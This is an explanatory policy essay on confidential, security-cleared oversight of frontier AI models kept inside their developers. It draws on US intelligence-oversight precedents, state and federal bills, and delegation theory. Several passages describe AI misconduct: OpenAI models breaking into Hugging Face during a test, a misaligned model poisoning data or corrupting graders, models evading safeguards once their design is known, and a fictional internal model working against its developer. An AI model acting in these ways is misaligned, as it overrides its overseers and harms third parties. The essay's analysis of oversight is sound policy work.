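# Security-cleared oversight of AI models used only inside their developers

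## What cleared oversight of internal AI models means

Cleared oversight of internal AI models is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that the public cannot see. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and use them internally before offering them to customers. Some models may never go on sale. Under cleared oversight, a small number of outsiders (legislators, officials, judges or technical experts) would receive confidential information about these models, or direct access to them, and would accept a duty not to disclose what they learn. The idea borrows from how democracies supervise their intelligence agencies. In the United States, the obvious precedent is the pair of congressional committees that oversee those agencies, and AI oversight could also take the form of a new committee. In *A Congressional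 Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress calls for such a committee to address the danger of automated AI research.

### Why a developer's best model may stay inside

Internal deployment is usually defined as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. This definition comes from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) object in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that it leaves out models that a company both sells and uses for its own sensitive work, such as research, training and safety testing. Their wider definition fits the problem better, because a developer can run a released model with more access and fewer restrictions than any customer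 gets.

Those differences are large. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which developers keep for research and which comply with any request. Employees may also let an internal model read and edit the company's private code and launch training runs for other models.

So far, most models have spent only a limited time in internal-only use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. For GPT-5, the only documented interval is the three weeks that the outside evaluator METR had with the model before release, though OpenAI may have started using it earlier. Anthropic ran an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from February 24, 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. It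 then declined to release Mythos Preview generally, citing the model's ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. At a House hearing in June, the subcommittee's chairman said that about 50 companies had access to the most advanced such model, according to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026).

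A company may hold a model back because it is dangerous or because it gives the company a competitive advantage, and the second reason may last longer. Researchers are the scarcest and most expensive labour an AI company has, and a model that does part of their work helps the company build the next model sooner. Stix and colleagues argue that this produces a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the leader extends its lead, and that companies may then cut back on outside sales to keep the advantage. Selling access to such a model would give rivals the same help. Limiting use to the company's own staff also makes security easier, since there are fewer people to watch.

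This part of the argument is still mostly a forecast. The intervals for GPT-4 and Mythos Preview do not show a steady increase, and Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, without mentioning a research lead. But the incentive is clear enough. Charnock and colleagues cite a fourfold average gain in productivity among Anthropic staff who used Mythos Preview, though the figure is Anthropic's own.

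When a model is released publicly, outsiders can examine it without the developer's permission. Customers complain when it misbehaves, academics probe it, journalists write about it, and competitors look for its weaknesses. The developer often fixes problems that become public. As Kwon and Casper point out, a purely internal model generates none of these signals, so outsiders learn only what the developer decides to tell them. A regulator may have the legal right to demand documents about a dangerous system and still not know that the system exists.

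Developers can also miss incidents involving their own models. In September 2026, ten members of the House wrote to House leaders about an incident in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to the letter, which FedScoop reported in *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, OpenAI had disclosed that it did not know of the breach for roughly a week. The members concluded that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting" of incidents. If an incident were confined to a developer's own servers, there would be no outside victim, as Hugging Face was here, to report it.

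Oversight of internal models matters more if AI speeds up AI research. An internal model that writes training code, generates training data or grades other models shapes later systems, including those the public will use, whereas an unreleased product in most industries affects few people. Kwon and Casper therefore call internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment. Delaney and colleagues most fear that a rogue employee, or a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, could poison the data or corrupt the automated graders used to train the next generation of models. They warn that the damage could compound from one generation to the next and be hard to detect. They also expect fast automated research to strain human staff's capacity to check it. Stix and colleagues worry that a company, or a few people within it, could accumulate great economic and political power before anyone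 outside noticed. OpenAI says it aims to build a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it may miss that date.

### How the United States oversees its secret agencies

American intelligence oversight starts with rules about who may see classified information. The government classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how much its disclosure would damage national security, and the agency where the information originates sets the level. Officials and congressional staff need a security clearance, granted after a background investigation, to read it. Members of Congress don't need one because their office entitles them to access, according to POGO's *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*.

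Limits on staff clearances are a bottleneck for congressional oversight. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), each House member may have two cleared personal staff, neither of whom may have access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category with extra controls that covers much of the most sensitive intelligence. Senators may also have two, or three if they sit on certain committees. Committee staff come under separate rules. The executive branch decides which of these staff receive clearances. ClearanceJobs' *The 411 on Congressional Security Clearances* (2023) describes some constitutional tension in this, since the same staff help Congress oversee the executive.

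The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence do most of the cleared oversight. Under *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, the president must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant anticipated ones. According to the Belfer Center's *Confrontation or Collaboration?*, a Harvard report on Congress and the intelligence agencies, Congress took that phrase from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and reads it as a duty to volunteer complete and timely accounts. The president must also promptly report illegal intelligence activity and any corrective action. But the same section of the U.S. Code states that nothing in it makes the committees' approval a condition for starting an activity.

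Covert action, meaning operations to influence events abroad without acknowledging the American role, has a stricter procedure. Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires the president to sign a written "finding" that the operation supports identifiable foreign-policy aims and is important to national security. The finding must name the agencies taking part and may not authorise anything that violates a statute or the Constitution. In an emergency the president may decide first and write the finding within 48 hours. The committees normally receive the finding before the operation begins.

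In extraordinary circumstances, the president may limit the report to the Gang of Eight, which consists of the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The president must give written reasons for the restriction and, within 180 days, either give all members of the two committees access to the finding or explain why the restriction should continue. For sensitive collection programmes, agencies sometimes brief only the four committee leaders, orally and with no notes. This practice has no basis in statute.

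The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2019) describes the dispute over such restricted briefings. Critics say that a legislator who cannot take notes, consult a lawyer or talk to colleagues cannot oversee anything. Defenders answer that the restrictions protect ongoing operations, and that the legislators briefed can still raise objections with the president or cut off funding through the budget. The defenders' argument depends heavily on this power over funding, which will matter in the comparison with private companies.

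Outside the committees, the FISA court, a panel of federal judges, rules on government requests for foreign-intelligence surveillance. It sits mostly in secret and usually hears only the government's side. Inspectors general audit and investigate their own agencies with some legal independence, and report to both Congress and the agency's head. Special access programs are classified programmes with tighter restrictions than the normal clearance levels impose. Title 10 of the U.S. Code bars the Defense Department from starting one until 30 days after it has notified the defence committees. The department may leave sensitive details out of its required reports on these programmes and give them only to each committee's chair and senior minority member. The duty to file annual reports on them lapsed at the end of 2021, but the statute still requires the advance notice.

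### Carrying the machinery over to an AI developer

Each part of this system has a rough counterpart in an AI company, real or imaginable.

| Part of the American system | Nearest counterpart for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Classification and clearances | The company's own tiers of access to models and records; a clearance or a binding confidentiality agreement for each overseer |
| Intelligence committees | A standing committee with a right to learn about internal models |
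| "Fully and currently informed" | A duty to report every significant new model, internal use and failure without waiting for a request |
| Covert-action finding | A signed decision by a named executive, with reasons, before extensive internal use begins |
| Gang of Eight | Notice to a handful of people when a capability is too dangerous to describe more widely |
| FISA court | A judge or panel that rules in advance on particular high-risk uses |
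| Inspector general | An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with continuing access to its models and records |
| Special access program | A closely held model project, with notice and a waiting period before it starts |

The finding carries over to internal AI models better than one might expect. Delaney and colleagues recommend that a developer write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing why that use is safe. As with a finding, someone has to put their reasons in writing, and an overseer can later compare those reasons with what happened.

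Like intelligence overseers, overseers of internal AI models also depend on those they oversee for information. The Belfer Center notes that Congress will usually have no knowledge of an intelligence operation without some cooperation from the executive. Kwon and Casper describe the same circular problem for AI, in which oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. Requiring developers to volunteer information eases the problem only if someone can find out when they have left something out.

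The FISA court is a weaker analogy. Its judges apply a legal standard to an application about a particular target, whereas an internal model keeps changing as staff retrain it and connect it to other systems. It is unclear what a judge would be authorising or when the authorisation would expire.

The larger differences are legal. Most of what a developer wants to hide is a trade secret: how it trains its models, how much computing power it devotes to each project, what it will launch next. Such material is not classified merely because it is valuable. The House secrecy oath, as the Congressional Research Service reports it, forbids members to disclose classified information, so its wording does not cover a company's research plans. Senators take no secrecy oath. A scheme for AI would therefore need its own confidentiality rules, or the government would have to classify some of the material.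 Classification has begun in one area. According to the chairman at the hearing that Hendrix transcribed, the executive order of June 2026 directed several departments to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities.

The analogy with intelligence oversight also fails on funding. Intelligence agencies depend on appropriations, and the U.S. Code bars them from spending money on an activity that Congress has refused to fund. A committee that dislikes what it hears in a briefing can therefore do something about it, even if it rarely does. Congress does not fund the developers, which raise money from investors and customers. It could cancel a government contract, but the rest of the business would keep running. Copying the briefings without a substitute for budget control would leave out the stronger half of the system.

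Finally, a developer is a private company, not part of the state. The president can order an agency to open its files, and the president and the heads of agencies have a duty to inform Congress. A private company has no such duty unless a law creates one, and it can resist oversight by asserting its property rights and going to court. But unlike the executive branch, it cannot invoke the president's constitutional authority over national security against a congressional committee, and it does not decide which congressional staff get clearances. The executive branch would be a second overseer of the developer, with its own interests, including an interest in using the models.

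### The case for confidentiality

If outside scrutiny is what internal models lack, the simplest remedy would be to publish everything about them. There are serious reasons not to.

The first is theft. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are in effect the model. Anyone who copies them can run it without the developer's safeguards and retrain it to remove any remaining caution, and the developer cannot recover the copy. Delaney and colleagues doubt that an internal model is easier to steal than a released one; it may be harder. They are concerned that a published account of how a company vets its staff, limits access and watches for theft would give a malicious insider a plan of the defences, and they propose putting that material in a confidential annex for regulators. Charnock and colleagues add that a description of the safeguards could help a misaligned model, one whose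 aims differ from its developer's, to evade them.

Some capabilities are also dangerous to describe. A full public account of how a model breaks into banks' or governments' systems would help attackers as well as defenders. Members at a House roundtable in April 2026 were already openly worried about Anthropic's disclosures about Mythos, the Associated Press reported in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026).

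Another argument against public disclosure is that it could speed up AI development, even when it is meant to make the field safer. Charnock and colleagues warn that if one company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to automated research, its competitors might feel compelled to do the same.

Candour may be the most important consideration for an overseer. The facts an overseer most needs often embarrass the company, such as a failed safeguard or a model left to work for days without review. Staff who expect their words to reach the press will probably write less down. Anthropic has confidentially given METR existing internal documents and answered its questions about the risks of Anthropic's models, which is more than most companies would publish. Charnock and colleagues concede that privacy cannot fully remove the deterrent to candour, since a regulator may also dislike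 what it finds. They favour giving summaries to the public and sensitive details to trusted third parties and regulators.

The strongest argument for cleared oversight is that without confidential scrutiny, the details that matter would get very little scrutiny. That argument depends on the people who receive those details being able to understand them, test them and get something changed. Intelligence law does not guarantee this, because it requires notice but leaves the decision with the president. Giving notice also benefits the party that gives it. According to the Belfer Center, the Bush administration cited more than a dozen briefings of the Gang of Eight as evidence that it had met its obligations over warrantless surveillance, while some of the legislators it had briefed denied having had any real chance to object.

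Legitimation is the public acceptance an activity gains because an overseer is known to have seen it, whether or not the overseer could check it. An AI developer could gain it by telling the public that cleared officials had reviewed a model that nobody else may examine. The central question about cleared oversight is whether those officials would catch problems the developer had missed or concealed and get them corrected, or whether they would mainly approve what the developer chose to show them.

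## What has been proposed and what the law already requires

California already requires AI developers to report confidentially on the risks of using their own models internally. New York will do so from January 2027, and a European code of practice contains a narrower version of the duty. At the federal level, US legislators and policy groups want to go further. Some propose a new committee of Congress, some want compulsory review by the US signals-intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), and others want private experts to examine the models. By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of these proposals.

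### Reports that developers already owe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. A disaster that began on the company's own servers would count if it caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

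Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office may show these summaries only to staff who need to know, and the public cannot obtain them through records requests. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury.

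Under SB 53, the developer assesses its own model and sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of that assessment. The law gives the office no right to test the model, so the office can notice that a summary is late or lacks detail, but it would struggle to tell whether one is wrong.

A late amendment to New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced the original article with a new one that has separate sections on transparency, reporting and disclosure by large developers. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Delaney and colleagues designed their guide to internal-use risk reports so that one document could satisfy the California and New York laws and the European code. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state measure to require annual independent audits of frontier models,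 according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a round-up of Washington policy.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a confidential "Model Report" on each of their most capable models. The report covers the model's risks and safeguards, and how the company has used it, including to develop or evaluate other models. Under the Act, the Commission may also demand access to a model to evaluate it, so officials can in principle check what a developer has told them.

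### A new committee of Congress

The Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, wants a joint select committee, with members from both chambers, to deal with automated AI research because it considers the threat "significant and time-sensitive enough for Congress to act decisively." The existing committees have not moved quickly. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft AI law in June 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they split it into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. By mid-September, none had reached the House floor.

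Several Senate Democrats have asked for a Senate committee on AI. Ruben Gallego and Ben Ray Luján each wrote to the Senate's leaders in September, and Luján argued that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper pressed the idea in November while withholding his endorsement in the contest to lead the Senate Democrats. One candidate, Chris Van Hollen, said he supported a joint committee, according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV.

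Van Hollen lost that contest to Chuck Schumer on December 1. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schumer has not said whether he supports a committee. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select panel. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

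Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, says that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense." He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the existing committees also have a practical advantage, because the intelligence committees already have the cleared staff and secure rooms that a new committee would have to acquire. Luján answers that the new committee he proposes would "complement, not displace" the others. That would reduce resistance but also leave the new committee with less authority.

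None of these senators has described a body that would examine unreleased models. Luján's committee would hold hearings, recommend policy and coordinate work across the Senate. His letter did not specify its membership or detail its jurisdiction. Hickenlooper wants to consolidate the Senate's discussion of AI. These are sensible jobs for a committee that writes laws, but it could do all of them without learning what models any company was running internally.

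One legal advantage of the congressional route is that the president cannot block it. Each chamber can create a select committee by its own resolution, and the two can create a joint committee by a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. This matters because President Trump has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation. A chamber can also give its committee the power to subpoena documents from companies, but a subpoena is most useful when the committee already knows what to ask for. A standing duty on developers to volunteer information, like the one intelligence agencies owe Congress, would need a statute, which the president could veto.

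Two looser arrangements would avoid the fight over jurisdiction. According to Lau and colleagues, more than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence community to find the causes of serious AI incidents. However, a caucus cannot compel answers. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a bipartisan commission of public and private members, modeled on those that followed the Cold War and the attacks of September 11. Such a commission could design a system of oversight but would be a poor substitute for one, since commissions report and disband while developers keep training models. Congress's record also gives reason for doubt, since its earlier working groups and committees on AI had produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps, according to *Congress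 Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, published by Hindustan Times in September.

### Compulsory review by the National Security Agency

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, 2026. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to their most powerful models before release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. Developers would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The agency would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30-day extension. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June, provides for a similar review, but only of models that developers volunteer.

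Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. He has a point about clearances, since an evaluator who cannot read classified reports on foreign hacking operations would struggle to judge how much a model would help the hackers. The NSA also has long experience of keeping secrets, which should reassure a company worried about protecting its own.

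The bill has two weaknesses as a way to oversee internal models. The review would look for capabilities that enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, but not for automated AI research, the danger that most worries the Center for American Progress. The bill also lets a developer deploy its model if the government misses the deadline. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but a short-staffed agency would approve models by default, and the public might not know which ones it had examined.

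### Private auditors and embedded evaluators

The most detailed proposal for expert scrutiny is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and sorts them by size. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

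The bill would require every large developer to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it had followed the framework. A company that followed a weak framework would still pass, so very large developers would also have to retain an "independent verification organization," licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, which the bill takes to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

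Verifiers would have a right of access to the staff, systems and unredacted records their work reasonably required. At least every six months, they would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften a report before the government saw it. They would also have to describe any material limit on their access. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

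Secrecy would constrain the annual auditors more than the verifiers. A developer could forbid auditors to take notes, copy documents or read them off-site. Critics of restricted intelligence briefings object to similar rules, but an auditor would still be better off than a legislator in such a briefing, because the auditor would have relevant technical experience and a legal right to the records. The bill allows only reasonable restrictions on verifiers, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

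Since the developer chooses its verifier, it may look for a lenient one. The bill's main defence is to require the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately safeguarded. This requirement doesn't apply if the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Verifiers therefore have a strong reason to put their doubts in writing. The rule may also encourage them to list every conceivable doubt, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

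Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of risks from internal use every three months, much as they do in California. All frontier developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, which would include the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt. The 72 hours would start only when the developer had learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. OpenAI did not know for roughly a week that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and under this rule that week would not have counted toward the deadline.

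Legislators would receive very little of this information. From 2028, Congress would get an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the confidential reports themselves, including those on internal use, so a state attorney general might know more about a company's internal models than the chair of a congressional intelligence committee.

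Trahan has been reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. The original would override state laws on the same subjects, including, according to Trahan's office, those of California, New York and Illinois. Her new version would override only weaker state laws. It would also require developers to disclose any recursive self-improvement (using AI systems to build their own successors with few people involved) and submit it to audit.

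Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile promised to accept a form of expert scrutiny. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory third-party testing in June. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, he committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

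The pledge has no legal force. In late October Baird was still urging the government to require embedded reviewers "right away." An evaluator who works inside a company every day could learn things that would not appear in a quarterly summary, such as which safeguards staff find inconvenient. But when access depends on an invitation, the company decides which records the evaluator opens and what the evaluator may tell the government, and it can withdraw the invitation. The *FRONTIER Act* would at least establish a verifier's access in statute.

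Other proposals differ mainly in how they combine insiders with outsiders. Stix and colleagues recommend that each developer set up an oversight board for internal deployment and share selected information with government agencies. Such a board would know the company well but would depend on it for its existence. Charnock and colleagues focus on what a developer should disclose about its internal models, their use by staff and their safeguards. Their scheme needs no new institution, though someone would still have to check the disclosures. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends that Congress require transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated research. It also recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models.

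*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, imagines a committee on which company leaders and government officials sit together after a leak reveals that the company's newest internal model may be working against its developer. The committee must decide whether to keep using the model, and the story has a different ending for each choice. The scenario is a forecast, so it is not evidence that such a committee would work, but it shows how late an overseer might arrive. The officials join the committee only after the model has taken over most of the company's research.

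### What each text would do about a model that is never released

| Text | Who sees | What they see | When | Whom they may tell | Internal use covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | California's Office of Emergency Services | Developer's risk summaries; incident reports | Every three months; incidents within 15 days | Staff who need to know; legislature gets anonymised incident data | Yes |
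| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Developer's risk reports; incident reports | Incidents within 72 hours | Officials, in confidence | Yes |
| EU code of practice | European Commission's AI Office | Model Report on risks, safeguards and uses | Around the time a model goes on the market | Officials bound by EU confidentiality rules | Partly |
| Joint or select committee | Legislators | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Aim of the Center for American Progress version |
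| American AI Security Act | NSA | Model; training, safety-test and deployment information | Before release; 30 days, plus up to 30 | Recommendations go to the developer | Only if internal use counts as deployment |
| FRONTIER Act: confidential reports | Under Secretary of Commerce; state attorneys general who opt in | Developer's risk summaries; incident reports | Every three months; incidents within 72 hours | Congress gets anonymised incident data | Yes |
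| FRONTIER Act: verifiers | Licensed private organisation | Unredacted records, staff, systems | Continuing; report at least every six months | Under Secretary and developer | Yes, for very large developers |
| Embedded evaluators (pledged) | Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Set by the company | Continuing | Set by the company | Depends on the terms |

Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA's review begins before a model's release, so it might never begin if a very large developer used a new model for its own AI research and never sold it. The developer would have to give the agency access only if that internal use counted as deployment.

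The EU's rules have a similar gap. Duties under the AI Act begin when a company places a model on the market. The Act's preamble exempts a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that its research model qualifies, and a regulator could answer that the model is essential to the next product. Kwon and Casper found similar ambiguity in American and European rules and warned that it could let internal systems escape oversight.

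The *FRONTIER Act* would apply to a model used only inside its developer, but the oversight would be confidential. The bill defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party, and lending it to an outside evaluator does not count. The developer would therefore not have to publish a transparency report on an internal model. SB 53 also ties its public reports to deployment. The federal bill would still require the developer's quarterly summary to cover risks from the model's use, and the verifier would have to assess those risks. A developer below the very-large threshold would owe the summary but need no verifier. To oversee internal models, the government would depend on the company's own account and an annual audit of whether the company had followed its own framework.

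The bill also forbids developers to make knowingly false statements in their public transparency reports, but it does not extend that ban to their confidential summaries of internal risk. Lying to a federal agency is already a crime under general law, but the omission is odd because outsiders can check the public reports for themselves and cannot check the summaries. Trahan could close this gap in her new version, though she will probably have to reintroduce the bill to do so, because any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when the present session ends in early January 2027.

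## What theories of delegation predict about secret oversight

An official who reads a developer's confidential risk summary must judge the work of people who know far more about the model than the official does. Political scientists call this the principal-agent problem. A principal authorises an agent to do a task, usually because the agent has skills the principal lacks, and those skills make the agent hard to check.

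McCubbins explains in *Abdication or Delegation?* that an agent can impose choices the principal would have rejected when the agent can act without asking first, the two want different things, and the principal cannot effectively check or reverse the result. Internal deployment can meet all three conditions. A developer may put a new model to work on its own research without anyone's consent. It wants to avoid a disaster, as the public does, but it also wants to stay ahead of its rivals. By the time an overseer hears of the decision, the company's staff may depend on the model.

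The theory does not fit AI developers perfectly, because Congress creates federal agencies and gives them their tasks, whereas nobody delegated AI research to OpenAI. But citizens would delegate the job of inspecting OpenAI's models to a cleared overseer, who would know things they do not. The public may therefore misjudge the overseer, just as the overseer may misjudge the developer.

McCubbins argues that legislators can oversee expert agencies because they need only enough information to infer whether an agency is serving their interests. He says they can get this information from their staff, interest groups and private citizens. The hard part is telling which information is accurate. His argument is encouraging for ordinary agencies, but it relies on outside sources that secrecy mostly removes.

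### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* that critics who thought Congress put little effort into watching the agencies it had created were looking for the wrong kind of effort. They distinguished "police patrols" from "fire alarms" (definitions quoted in Johnson 2003, *Governing in the Absence of Angels*). In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative to find and discourage violations. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse the agency of violating Congress's goals, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself.

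Legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms. They spend less time looking for trouble, and the trouble they hear about matters to constituents, who may reward them for fixing it. McCubbins says that alarms are the most common form of congressional oversight and probably more effective than patrols. The balance may have changed since 1984. Johnson cites data from the political scientist Joel Aberbach showing that later Congresses patrolled more than they responded to alarms, at least in domestic policy.

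For an alarm to work, someone outside the agency has to learn of a decision, realise that it affects them, gather evidence and take it to a person who can act. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 helps with each of these steps. As McCubbins describes it, the act requires an agency to announce that it is considering an issue, invite comments, address the evidence and keep a public record.

Secrecy prevents most alarms from being raised, because people whom a secret programme harms may never hear of it. Those who suspect something cannot get the documents to prove it. The overseer cannot ask an outside specialist about a puzzling briefing. The Congressional Research Service's *A Perspective on Congress's Oversight Function* lists a "dearth of outside assistance" among the constraints on intelligence oversight.

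If a model never leaves its developer, few people can raise an alarm about it except the company's employees and contractors and the occasional victim, such as Hugging Face. An overseer must also decide whether to believe them. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, summarises a model in which a source is credible if it makes a sacrifice, would be penalised for lying, or is known to want what Congress wants. An employee who gives up a large salary to report a danger has made such a sacrifice. A rival company's complaint deserves more suspicion, since the rival gains if regulators slow the leader down, though it may also want to protect its reputation with them. Secrecy therefore makes legal protection for employees who speak up especially valuable, because they are among the few people who can still raise an alarm.

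Otherwise, cleared overseers must patrol. Simon (2013) applies the two models to intelligence oversight, which in Congress has ranged from day-to-day analysis to reviews of past failures. Patrolling takes time, and a legislator who fixes a classified problem cannot tell voters about it. In an essay ten years after the September 11 attacks, the political scientist Amy Zegart argued that the oversight system served legislators' re-election and their committees' turf better than it served the national interest. Few legislators take part. According to War on the Rocks, most never see the classified annex that contains the substance of the annual intelligence bill, so a small group of members and staff has to ask the right questions.

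Adding overseers may not improve oversight. In a model by the political scientist Sean Gailmard, several legislative principals can each spend resources to monitor the same agent, but whatever one learns leaks to the others. Each is then tempted to let the others do the work, and together they may monitor too little even though they all want the same thing. California, New York, the European Commission and a federal agency could likewise monitor too little if each assumed that another had examined a model closely. Strict confidentiality between them would reduce the temptation, but each would then have to do all the investigating itself.

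### Who checks the cleared overseer?

Even if a cleared overseer is able and patrols diligently, citizens have to decide whether to trust that overseer without seeing the work. The political theorist Rahul Sagar has written the fullest account of this difficulty. State secrecy protects national security but can also hide wrongdoing, and nobody can tell whether it is doing so without seeing the secrets.

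The idea of showing secrets to a small trusted body is old. Sagar's *Secrets and Leaks* describes how John Milton and other defenders of the English Commonwealth, the republic that followed the execution of Charles I, wanted to entrust sensitive business to a small council. Clement Walker, a critic of the republic, complained that its Council of State had merely replaced the king with "forty tyrants" who worked "privately and in the dark."

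Sagar makes a similar objection to a core group in Congress with access to everything. Its members would attract suspicion themselves because "their own conduct as overseers is shielded from public view," as quoted in the Claremont Review of Books. He also thinks the executive's control over information gives lawmakers little chance of uncovering what a president has decided to hide.

Sagar sees problems with giving the job to judges or experts. According to a 2014 review of *Secrets and Leaks* in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, he thinks judges are poorly placed to assess the damage from exposing an intelligence programme. In a 2013 summary of part of the book, he considers a "secrecy regulator," a court or expert panel that would settle disputes over what the president must tell Congress. He doubts that people insulated from policymaking could distinguish a cover-up from delicate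 diplomacy. He also argues that they could not weigh the costs and benefits of sharing a secret objectively, because someone who prizes public participation will weigh them differently from someone who prizes security. Finally, political factions would be tempted to capture the regulator, and the public could not tell whether they had succeeded, because the regulator would have to hear cases in private with only one side present.

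Sagar wrote those passages before Edward Snowden disclosed surveillance operations that the FISA court had secretly approved. He took the subsequent criticism of the court as support for his argument.

Some of his objections apply to AI more than others. An expert can test whether a model can break into a computer network, so part of the job is more objective than judging a diplomatic secret. Whether the risk is worth taking is still a question of values. The danger of capture applies most directly, because many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to inspect them will have worked for an AI company or hope to.

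Sagar concludes that the public must tolerate leaks to the press because they are the only credible check on the executive, but should treat them sceptically because an anonymous leaker may have partisan aims. In effect, he relies on fire-alarm oversight, even though the leaks that raise the alarm are illegal. Leaks may be a weaker check on AI developers, because a company that guards its model weights carefully against its own staff will probably also be good at preventing leaks.

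A more modest remedy is for the overseer to publish facts about its work that reveal no secrets, such as how many models it examined, what the developer refused to show it and how often it demanded changes. Citizens would still depend on the overseer's own account, but if it reported never demanding a change, they could at least ask why.

### The legitimation argument and the reply to it

Sagar fears that citizens will come to distrust an overseer they cannot check. They may do more harm by trusting one too readily. The legitimation argument against cleared oversight goes as follows:

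1. The public cannot examine an internal model for itself.
2. It learns that a cleared overseer has seen the model and has issued no warning.
3. It takes this silence as evidence that nothing is seriously wrong.
4. A weak overseer would often have been silent anyway, because the developer showed it too little, or because it did not understand what it saw or could not speak about it.
5. The public therefore becomes more willing to accept the model although the model is no safer, and demands for better scrutiny weaken.

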